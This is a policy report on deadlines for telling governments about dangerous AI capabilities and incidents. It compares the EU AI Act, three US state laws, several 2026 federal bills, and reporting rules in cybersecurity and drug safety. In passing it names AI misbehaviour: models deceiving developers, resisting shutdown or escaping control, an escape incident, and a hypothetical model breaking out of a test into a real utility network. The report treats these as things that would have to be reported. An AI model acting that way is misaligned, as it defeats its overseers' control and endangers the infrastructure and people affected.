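The EU AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission once the model meets the Act's test for "high-impact capabilities" or the company knows that it will. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the company must do this without delay, and within two weeks at most. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself when it finds out.

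The Act's criterion is general ability. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. According to the Act's explanatory text (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*), the notice is especially relevant to this computing threshold because companies plan training and set aside computing power well in advance. The notice can therefore reach the Commission before training ends, earlier than any report based on tests could.

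But such an early notice is of little use to defenders. It shows that a company is building a very capable model, but not whether the model can break into hospital networks or design a toxin. The two-week limit resembles a registration deadline more than a deadline for reporting a discovery, because a company that notifies the Commission in March and discovers such a capability in June does not have to send a second notice under Article 52.

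For incidents, Article 55 requires providers of these models to inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, "without undue delay". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this into days for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary. The time runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
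- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A signatory then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. This is a staged report, with a short early notice followed by fuller ones at fixed dates. The Code is also stricter about stolen weights than the state laws are, because signatories must report a serious theft even if nobody has been injured.

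Capability findings also reach the AI Office more slowly under the Code. A signatory normally gives the Office a detailed safety report on a model by the time it places the model on the market. It must update the report if new evidence materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Discovering a dangerous skill after release could count as such evidence. The company has a reasonable time to prepare the update, then five business days after confirming it to share it with the Office. Because the five days start only when the company has finished its analysis, they do not limit how long the analysis takes.

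The table sets the main duties side by side, together with the White House demand of October 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Time allowed | Recipient | Does it cover a capability found in testing, with no harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incidents | Frontier developers | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | No, except some deception of the developer |
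| New York, incidents (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Same as California |
| Illinois, incidents (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Same as California |
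| All three states, internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The same state offices | Yes, if the company links it to internal use |
| All three states, release-time reports | Large frontier developers | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | The public | Yes, in summary and with redactions |
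| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Providers of general-purpose models | The model meets, or will meet, the test for high-impact capabilities | Two weeks | European Commission | General ability only |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the models classified under Article 52 | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| EU Code of Practice, incidents | Signatories | Awareness of the model's involvement in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
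| White House demand | AI companies | An incident involving their models | "Immediately" | Federal government | No |

### Federal requests

No federal statute sets a comparable deadline, though members of Congress have proposed some. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which is voluntary, seeks early access to advanced models. This could make a report less necessary, because government testers might discover a capability themselves. But a company that can choose when to hand over its model can delay that testing.

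The Super Intelligence Force's demand of 9 October that companies report incidents "immediately" sounds stricter than any state law, since the word ordinarily means less than 72 hours. However, the demand does not cover capabilities, and it comes from the White House rather than from statute. A company that ignored it would risk angering the administration, which may be a strong deterrent after the export-control order of June. The task force's planned reporting process could define "immediately" for incidents without covering capabilities.

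Federal guidance could become binding through the states. All three laws let state officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter. A developer that opts to follow the designated document satisfies the state's incident-reporting rule by meeting those standards, but breaks state law if it falls short of them. Voluntary incident practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA or CISA could gain legal force if they were strict enough. Illinois would also require the federal document to include independent audits, and New York would still require copies of the reports. In California and New York the mechanism covers only incident reporting, so designated guidance on capabilities would not gain the same force. Illinois's version covers its whole Act, so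 if a document designated there also required capability reports, that duty might bind any developer that had opted to follow it.

### Companies' own promises

Companies could commit to faster reports, but the 2025 editions of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety frameworks gave no number of days for telling a government. Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than its baseline standard. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with appropriate authorities if a model reached one of its capability thresholds and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. OpenAI committed to publishing results with major releases.

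Anthropic's promise is the closest to a capability report, because it applied whether or not the company had the danger under control. Google DeepMind's version left more to judgement, because a company that believed its safeguards were adequate could conclude that the risk was no longer unmitigated and that it had nothing to share. Defenders might still need the information, since the company's safeguards would not protect them from another developer's model.

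SB 53 can make such promises legally enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If a company committed in its framework to notifying the government within seven days of crossing a capability threshold, California could enforce that deadline without new legislation. But the risk of a penalty also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave such a commitment out. A company that has made the commitment can later withdraw it by changing its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

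### What is known of filings in California

California's incident rule has been in force since January 2026, but the public cannot see how companies have used it. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers the state's government, reported that people would not be able to obtain incident reports through records requests. Officials can share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. The internal-use summaries are also exempt from records requests.

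Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement the law. They argue that the state still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they count how it triages that information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk. Any eventual total of incident reports therefore calls for caution, because a small number could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that companies missed them, or that the law's definition excluded most of what went wrong.

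California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report, starting on 1 January 2027, with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's annual reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. California's report must cover critical safety incidents but not the internal-use summaries, so it may reveal nothing about how many dangerous capabilities companies have found or how long they took to tell the state.

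## What deadlines has the US federal government considered?

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the first federal schedule for reporting AI capabilities. The rule would have carried out the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order by requiring companies developing dual-use foundation models to report every quarter. Their reports would have included the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Companies would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and 7 days to reply to requests for clarification.

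The proposal covered capabilities directly, so a company would have had to report its test results even if nobody had misused the model. But both short deadlines applied only to correspondence after a report had arrived, so a company that obtained an alarming result the day after filing could have waited about three months to report it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposed in its public comment on the rule that companies notify the government of unforeseen behaviour within one week. The government would have learned of real surprises much sooner, but "unforeseen" is an awkward criterion for reporting dangerous capabilities. A company that runs a hacking test every month because it expects its models to improve could say it had foreseen a high score.

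The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry towards national defence and gather information about what it can produce. Officials had used the information-gathering power for limited surveys. A duty to report test results every quarter, with no end date, looks more like continuing regulation, and critics doubted that the Act allowed it. The proposal lapsed after the order was revoked in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. A statute would avoid both weaknesses, because Congress can create a continuing duty and a new president can't revoke it on taking office.

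### Seven days for a capability

In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed such a statute, H.R. 9477. Its title, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is misleading, because the bill also covers capabilities. A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce after it knows, or reasonably believes, that "reportable activity" has occurred. The term includes:

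- capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software, industrial systems or critical infrastructure;
- capabilities that could materially help someone develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can greatly speed up or automate AI research;
- attempts by a model to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or otherwise escape human control;
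- theft of model weights, and attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success;
- near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented from becoming serious.

The bill covers cyber and weapons capabilities only if they are serious enough to threaten national security or public safety, but nobody has to have used them. It exempts behaviour that a company provokes in a test only if the behaviour involves evading control, the model is not in production use, and the model would not be expected to behave similarly in production. A company whose tests show that its model can help make a nerve agent would therefore have to report this within a week. Under the state laws, the company could wait to report the same finding until a quarterly summary or the model's release.

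The clause on AI research is weaker. Researchers normally ask a model to do research, so a company could argue that whatever the model achieved was prompted and therefore not reportable. The wording may be meant for models that start such work unprompted, but it would exclude much of the evidence a company is likely to have.

Developers would have no obligations on the day the bill became law, because the Secretary would first have 180 days to set the thresholds that determine which models and developers it covers. Those thresholds could be based on capability, so the law could cover a specialised biological model that used too little computing power to fall under the state laws.

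The bill asks for a "detailed description" within seven days, which is short for a finished analysis. However, most of the listed contents would be required only "to the extent known" when the company files, and supplemental reports would follow as it learned more. Reporting would therefore be staged, with no fixed dates for the later reports. Commerce would also have to require faster reports where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but it could decide how much faster.

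Each report would have to give the date or approximate period of the discovery. If companies complied, officials could for the first time compare the date a company found a capability with the date it told the government. The Secretary could subpoena records to check those dates and could fine a company up to $2 million for a violation, with each further day counting as a separate violation.

The bill would also give the Commerce Department 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days to inform them of other reports. The department could pass reports to other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, but would have no deadline for doing so, so a senator might hear of a threat to the power grid before the grid's operators do.

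In return for reporting quickly, companies would get legal protection. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no level of government could use the information to regulate that developer. A plaintiff could still sue using evidence obtained elsewhere. These terms would address much of the fear, described earlier, that a candid report could be used against the developer.

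The bill's protections may not ease a company's fear of losing its product if it reports. Reports would go to the Commerce Department, which used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The bill forbids using a report to regulate the company that sent it, but lets any agency use the report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security. Commerce could describe a new order against a model as either regulation or a response to such a risk, and a company deciding whether to report would want to know which interpretation the department's lawyers preferred.

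### Three days for an incident

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a broader system, first in a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification of companies' safety work among the draft's provisions for advanced models. The draft reportedly gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the same deadline as in California.

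The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) had a 72-hour reporting deadline by the time its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion two days earlier. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, called an escape that week "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

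The 72 hours would start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The developer would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The states' 24-hour limit for imminent danger would also apply, with those reports going to a law enforcement agency.

The bill uses the states' four-part definition of an incident but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and for loss of control over a model. A company would therefore have to report the theft of its weights within three days even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so developers could disagree about whether a model that escapes a test environment for ten minutes qualifies.

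This definition still doesn't count a capability as an incident, so companies would report test findings through the same slower routes as in the states, the quarterly internal-use summary and the release-time report. The bill does improve the release-time report. A company that redacts the public report would have to send the full version to the Under Secretary. A company that releases a model confidentially for security reasons could postpone publication, but only if it gave the Under Secretary the report by the day of the release. If the bill had been law in April, officials might have received a report on Mythos Preview under that provision.

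One faster route would apply to the largest companies, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess how well it controls catastrophic risks. If new capabilities led the verifier to decide that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. If it found that inadequate protection posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have at most 72 hours, as in Anthropic's draft bill, to alert the Secretary. But both periods start with the verifier's conclusion, and the company has to give the verifier information only "upon request", so the verifier could not ask for the result of a test it did not know about.

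Unlike Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act does not generally prevent courts or regulators from using an incident report against the company that sent it. It does offer a more predictable procedure for restricting a model. The Secretary could order a company to suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. No other official, including the President, could restrict a model on that ground by a different route. That might reassure a company worried about another sudden order like June's, although an official could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as export control.

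### Early access instead of early notice

In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies, researchers and others voluntarily report incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with no time limit. It would also require providers to give the National Security Agency access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it.

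The duty applies to models that meet criteria similar to the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Government testers could look for dangerous capabilities without relying on the company's account of them. Operators of critical infrastructure could also test the model against copies of their own systems in a secure NSA facility before its public release. None of the House proposals gives defenders that kind of practical help.

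But 21 days is little time to find a flaw in a power network, let alone repair it across an industry. The company might have known about the capability for months, and the bill doesn't require it to tell the NSA where to look. A company that kept the model for its own use would never have to hand it over.

### One finding under five proposals

Suppose a company is still training a large model, and on 3 May the model completes a simulated attack on a power utility. The test runs on an isolated copy of the utility's network and harms nobody. The company accepts the result that day. The company is large enough to meet every size threshold and plans to release the model on 12 July.

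Moran's bill would require the company to report to Commerce by 10 May if the simulation was realistic enough to show a serious danger to real utilities. The company might argue that a single success against a simplified network did not show such a danger. It might also argue that the bill did not yet cover an unfinished model, unless Commerce had written its thresholds to include models in training. If Commerce received the report on 10 May and saw no imminent risk, it would have until 9 June to inform Congress.

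The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit would not start, because the company kept control of the model throughout. The June draft's 15-day limit also applied to incidents, and a successful simulation would probably not have counted as one. The table gives the latest date on which the finding, or the model itself, would reach a federal office under each proposal.

| Proposal | Does the finding itself start a deadline? | What the government receives, and when | Recipient |
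|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, 2024 | No | Test results in the next quarterly report, around the end of June | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, if the danger is serious and the model is covered | A report by 10 May | Secretary of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably not | No incident report | None for an incident report |
| FRONTIER Act | No | A summary around 30 June if the company sees a risk from internal use; otherwise a report by release on 12 July | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
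| Warner's bill | No | Access to the model by 21 June, but no notice of the finding | National Security Agency |

If the company then cancelled the release, Warner's deadline would no longer apply, and the FRONTIER Act's report would no longer be due on 12 July. Moran's deadline would still apply, because it is the only one of the five that requires a company to tell the government promptly about the discovery itself, whatever the company later decides to do with the model.

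If the model had instead broken out of the simulation and entered a real utility's network on 3 May, the FRONTIER Act would probably treat this as a loss of control and require a report by 6 May. Moran's bill would allow until 10 May, unless Commerce had set a shorter limit for imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act would therefore be the faster of the two House bills after an escape, but it could leave officials uninformed for two months about a model that was capable of the same attack and had not escaped.

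None of these proposals sets a deadline for warning the utility. Moran's bill would probably allow Commerce to warn it, since the bill preserves the use of reports to prevent harm. Warner's bill would let the utility run its own tests. A company could also call the utility directly.

### The dispute over state law

Most of the public argument about the Obernolte–Trahan proposals has been about pre-emption, the power of federal law to displace state law, and much less has been about the number of hours allowed for reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have restricted state laws for three years. The pre-emption in the July bill has no end date but covers a narrower range of subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting.

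The last category is broader than its name suggests, because it includes "other events" in a model's development or testing that bear on its potential to cause catastrophic harm. The simulated attack on the utility would very likely count. The bill would therefore probably prevent New York from requiring developers to report the attack within a week, even though the bill itself has no such requirement. For capability reports, that would be worse than having no federal law, because states could no longer require them.

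Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" in a story carried by ArcaMax. He objected that existing state protections would become the most that any state could require. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but opposes a broad bar on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of such a provision (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies more strongly to the July text, which would bind states indefinitely.

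Industry wants one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent requirements weigh most on small businesses. His concern about inconsistency is somewhat relevant here, since the states' time limits for reporting much the same incidents will soon differ. The burden on small businesses is a weak objection here, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can easily file the same short form three times.

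The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state rules as soon as it became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. For up to six months, a developer might have no duty to report under state law and no federal office ready to receive reports. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. That would close the gap without giving up the single national standard.

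Moran's bill avoids most of this dispute because it has no general pre-emption clause. States could keep their deadlines, though they could not use a company's federal report to regulate that company. This would cause some duplication, since a single theft of model weights that led to a death could require separate reports to Commerce and three states.

### The bills in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still pending in committee in September. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

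Trahan has begun rewriting hers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that on 19 November she published a summary under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. New York could then probably add a deadline for reporting capabilities, while the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day one. Somebody would still have to decide which law is more protective when one sets a shorter deadline and the other covers more kinds of findings.

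Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Trahan may go ahead without him. She would then lose the Republican co-author who made the bill bipartisan, and a Republican president could still veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but predicts that divided government will make its scope and timing uncertain. Moran will be in the minority, but he now co-chairs a cross-party group on AI safety with more than two dozen House members, which might help him get his seven-day limit into someone else's bill.

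Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Trahan's new version would also expand the reporting of safety incidents. Her office had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it was not yet clear whether the expansion would cover dangerous capabilities that have not caused an incident.

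## What have reporting deadlines done in other fields?

Drug companies, software makers and health ministries have had reporting deadlines for years. Most reports arrive on time, but many of the late ones are months late. Few researchers have compared similar organisations with and without a deadline, so it has been much easier to count late reports than to learn whether deadlines make reports come sooner. The fields also differ in how much judgement a report requires. An AI company has to decide whether a test result amounts to a dual-use capability, which takes more judgement than a hospital needs to report a patient's death.

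### Cyber incidents and data breaches

The best-known American 72-hour rule for cyber incidents has not yet taken effect, so nobody can yet measure whether its notices help defenders. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, largely in response to attacks such as the one on Colonial Pipeline the year before. Once a final rule is in force, operators in 16 sectors, including electricity, water and hospitals, will have 72 hours to report a serious incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA missed its target of September 2026 and sent the rule to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

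CISA's difficulties are still a useful warning. According to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026), the agency's 2024 draft would cover about 316,000 organisations, and critics say that it is too broad, does not make clear which incidents count and conflicts with dozens of existing rules. A rule on AI capabilities should be easier to manage because it would cover far fewer companies, but defining what they must report could cause just as much trouble. Moran's bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its thresholds, which looks optimistic given that CISA has needed more than four years for its rule.

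CISA's guidelines tell federal civilian agencies to report a possible compromise of a federal system within one hour of their main security team identifying it. Agencies may send a best estimate and correct it later. An earlier version of the one-hour rule covered even low-risk breaches of personal data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *Agency Responses to Breaches of Personally Identifiable Information Need to Be More Consistent* (2013) that such reports might provide little value and divert staff from dealing with the breaches. An hour can matter when an intruder is moving through a network, but it would rarely matter for an AI capability that is months from spreading. A one-hour deadline would therefore expose companies to the risks of rushed reporting for almost no gain in lead time.

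Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning important to investors. The four days run from that decision, not from the discovery of the incident, as the law firm Debevoise (2024) explains. Although this might have encouraged companies to put off deciding, early filers often disclosed an incident before they had decided whether it was material, according to Bloomberg Law's *Companies Take Conservative Approach to New SEC Rules* (2024).

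These cautious filings were few, with only 11 companies using the new disclosure item in its first 100 days, but they made it harder for investors to see which incidents mattered. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, an SEC official urged companies in May 2024 to use the mandatory item only for material incidents. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, counted 41 companies that disclosed a new incident from April 2024 onwards, of which 26 used a voluntary item and 15 used the mandatory one. Given a separate place for uncertain reports, many companies apparently used it instead of the mandatory item.

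Companies that were unsure whether a cybersecurity incident was material tended to disclose it to the SEC early. This is mildly encouraging, because deciding that an AI model is dangerous requires similar judgement. But a company that has suffered a cyberattack may expect customers, employees or the attackers to reveal it. An AI company with an alarming test result has much less reason to fear that someone else will announce it first.

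The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, requires organisations to notify a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Britain applied the same rule, and organisations there were soon contacting the regulator about many breaches they did not have to report. James Dipple-Johnstone, then deputy commissioner at the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in September 2018 that its telephone line was receiving about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third of the callers concluded, after talking to an official, that they had nothing reportable. He also said that some organisations were reporting breaches simply to be transparent or to protect themselves.

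The European Commission has proposed extending the EU's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The proposal would also reduce the number of notices by concentrating on higher-risk breaches. The EU's member governments backed both changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). EU data-protection authorities also support them, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The 72-hour limit still applied that month because talks could not begin until the Parliament had agreed its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

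The extra day may matter less than the higher threshold. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) welcomed the 96-hour limit but expected it to make "very little difference for most companies". First notices contain little detail, and a fuller report follows once the company has investigated. An extra day would probably also make little difference to a short first notice about a capability.

#### Do fixed dates bring notices forward?

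American states can be compared because only some of them set a number of days for telling consumers about a data breach. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026), an advocacy group, counts 20 that do. Most of the others use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay", which the group calls difficult to enforce. In 2018 eight states adopted limits of 30, 45 or 60 days. RADAR, which sells software for handling breaches, then compared how quickly its customers sent notices under laws with and without a fixed number of days.

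RADAR reported in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that most organisations took about the same time to report in states with a numerical deadline as in states without one. In states without one, 11 per cent were slower and 16 per cent were faster. RADAR suggests that some companies apply one internal time limit everywhere, which may be shorter than the law requires.

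This is weak evidence that fixed dates make no difference. RADAR did not give a sample size, and companies that buy such software may be better organised than most. More importantly, a company that must notify customers in Colorado within 30 days may find it simplest to notify everyone else at the same time. Colorado's deadline would speed up notices in states without one, and a comparison between states would not show the effect. AI developers may do the same when New York's 72-hour limit begins, since a company that has already written a report for New York gains little by holding it back from California for another 12 days.

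*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) tested whether breach laws reduce harm, using reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission since 2000. It used a method called synthetic control, which compares each state after it adopts a legal provision with a composite of other states that had a similar record before adoption. A requirement to notify state regulators reduced reported identity theft by about 10 per cent, while basic notification laws reduced it by 3 to 5 per cent. Laws that made companies disclose breaches even when they judged the risk low increased reported identity theft by about 5 per cent.

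That increase is surprising, and some of it may come from people who received a notice, checked their accounts and reported a theft they would otherwise have missed. These results concern who receives a notice and which breaches require one, so they don't show whether a 72-hour deadline works better than a 15-day one. They suggest that a rule for AI capabilities should send reports to an office with the power to act, and that making companies report every minor finding may do harm. The comparison is loose, because a consumer can freeze a credit account after a breach notice, but a hospital can't protect itself from a new kind of cyberattack so easily.

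### Software flaws

In computer security, the best-known deadlines apply to the software's maker rather than to whoever finds the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, reports them privately to the maker and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. The team enforces the deadline through the threat of publication, without government involvement.

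Publicizing a flaw seems to make software makers repair it faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of flaws to software makers, with records from SecurityFocus, a public source of information about flaws. It estimated how likely a maker was to release a repair at any given moment if it had not already done so. That likelihood rose nearly two and a half times once the flaw was public. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than makers of closed software.

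The study measured the effect of publication. Project Zero's own figures come closer to measuring the effect of a deadline announced in advance. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws that the team reported under its 90-day limit from 2019 to 2021. Makers fixed 351 of them, or 93 per cent. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. These figures show that large software companies can usually meet a 90-day deadline. They don't show how long repairs would have taken without one, because the team had no comparison group and makers were also improving their repair processes for other reasons during those years.

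A coordinator could not enforce a capability deadline by threatening to publish, because publishing would alert hostile actors to a danger that no single company could fix. Even a partial announcement might be risky. Since 2025, Project Zero has named the affected company and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Attackers learn little from this, because every large program has flaws, but they would learn much more from news that a model has acquired a rare and dangerous skill.

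AI has also strained the 90-day period, which suits a maker that receives a manageable number of reports. Suppose its engineers can repair 20 flaws a week, or about 257 in 90 days. If someone uses an AI model to find 1,000 flaws in the maker's software and reports them all on the same day, about 740 will still be open at the deadline. The finder must then either publish hundreds of unrepaired flaws or let the deadline pass. The bottleneck Anthropic describes in Project Glasswing suggests this is already a practical problem.

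False reports take up the same engineers' time. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because worthless submissions, many written with AI, were overwhelming them. An office that received capability reports would have fewer senders, but each report could take specialists much longer to check than a report of a flaw in one program.

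### Drugs and medical devices

Drug regulators have long given companies less time to report more serious cases. A British protocol for a drug trial, *Use of drug therapy in the management of symptomatic ureteric stones*, sets out the usual deadlines. If researchers suspect that a drug caused an unexpected reaction that was fatal or life-threatening, they have 7 days to tell the regulator and 8 days to send follow-up information. For other serious and unexpected reactions, they have 15 days. In both cases the time runs from when they first know a minimum set of facts, so they need not wait for proof that the drug was responsible.

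Once a drug is on sale, regulators in the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan and China all require reports of serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. China also requires a preliminary notice within 24 hours of a death that a medicine may have caused, with the full report due by day 15. The preliminary notice gives its regulator an earlier warning but less complete information.

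*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined how well companies meet the 15-day limit in the United States, using 1.6 million reports that companies sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2004 to 2014. About 90 per cent arrived on time. According to The Rheumatologist, 160,383 were late, and nearly 40,500 of those involved a death. Almost 40,000 took more than six months.

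Drug companies missed the deadline for about 12 per cent of reports involving a death, compared with about 9 per cent of other reports (Andrews 2015, *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*). A death may take longer to investigate, but the FDA does not ask companies to establish the cause or even to check that the original report is accurate. The researchers saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months. Marinovic concluded that either the rules were unreasonable or the FDA enforced them weakly.

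The true record may be worse, because companies supplied the dates themselves. A company can avoid the 15-day limit by classifying a serious reaction as not serious or by misstating when it learned of the reaction, and the FDA has sent warning letters about both practices. An AI company could avoid a deadline more easily, because it decides which tests to run and when a result is firm enough to count, and there is no outside doctor or patient with a copy of the original complaint.

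A larger study of medical devices found a similar pattern. Manufacturers have 30 days to report a death, serious injury or malfunction. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, American researchers examined 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71 per cent of them within 30 days, 4.5 per cent after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1 per cent later than that.

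About 600,000 reports in the data behind Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) were late, or 16 per cent of those with usable dates. The headline overstates the lateness because it also counts reports with missing or invalid dates as late, and these made up 15 per cent of the total. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the 600,000 late reports. The late rate was 22.4 per cent for the riskiest class of devices and 6.9 per cent for the least risky.

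In both studies, late reports were more common where the stakes were higher. The researchers could not tell whether companies were stalling or serious cases were harder to process. Either explanation would be a problem for a capability deadline, because an AI company's most dangerous finding is likely to be both the hardest to verify and the most damaging to disclose. The device study also shows that asking for a discovery date, as Moran's bill would, is not enough if companies can leave it blank or enter an invalid one.

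*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* estimates how much sooner statistical methods would have linked certain drugs to side effects if every report had reached the FDA 15 days after the patient fell ill. Two of the methods would have linked rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, to a severe form of muscle breakdown within about a month of the drug's release instead of after five to seven months. One method would have detected a previously unknown reaction in 9 to 11 months instead of 18 to 20.

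No reporting deadline could achieve all of that gain. The legal 15 days start when the company hears about a reaction, but the calculation starts when the patient falls ill, so it also removes the time patients take to see a doctor and doctors take to recognise a side effect and tell the company. Drug regulators need many reports before they can see a pattern, whereas a coordinator could act on a single convincing capability report, so one late report could do more harm in AI than in drug safety.

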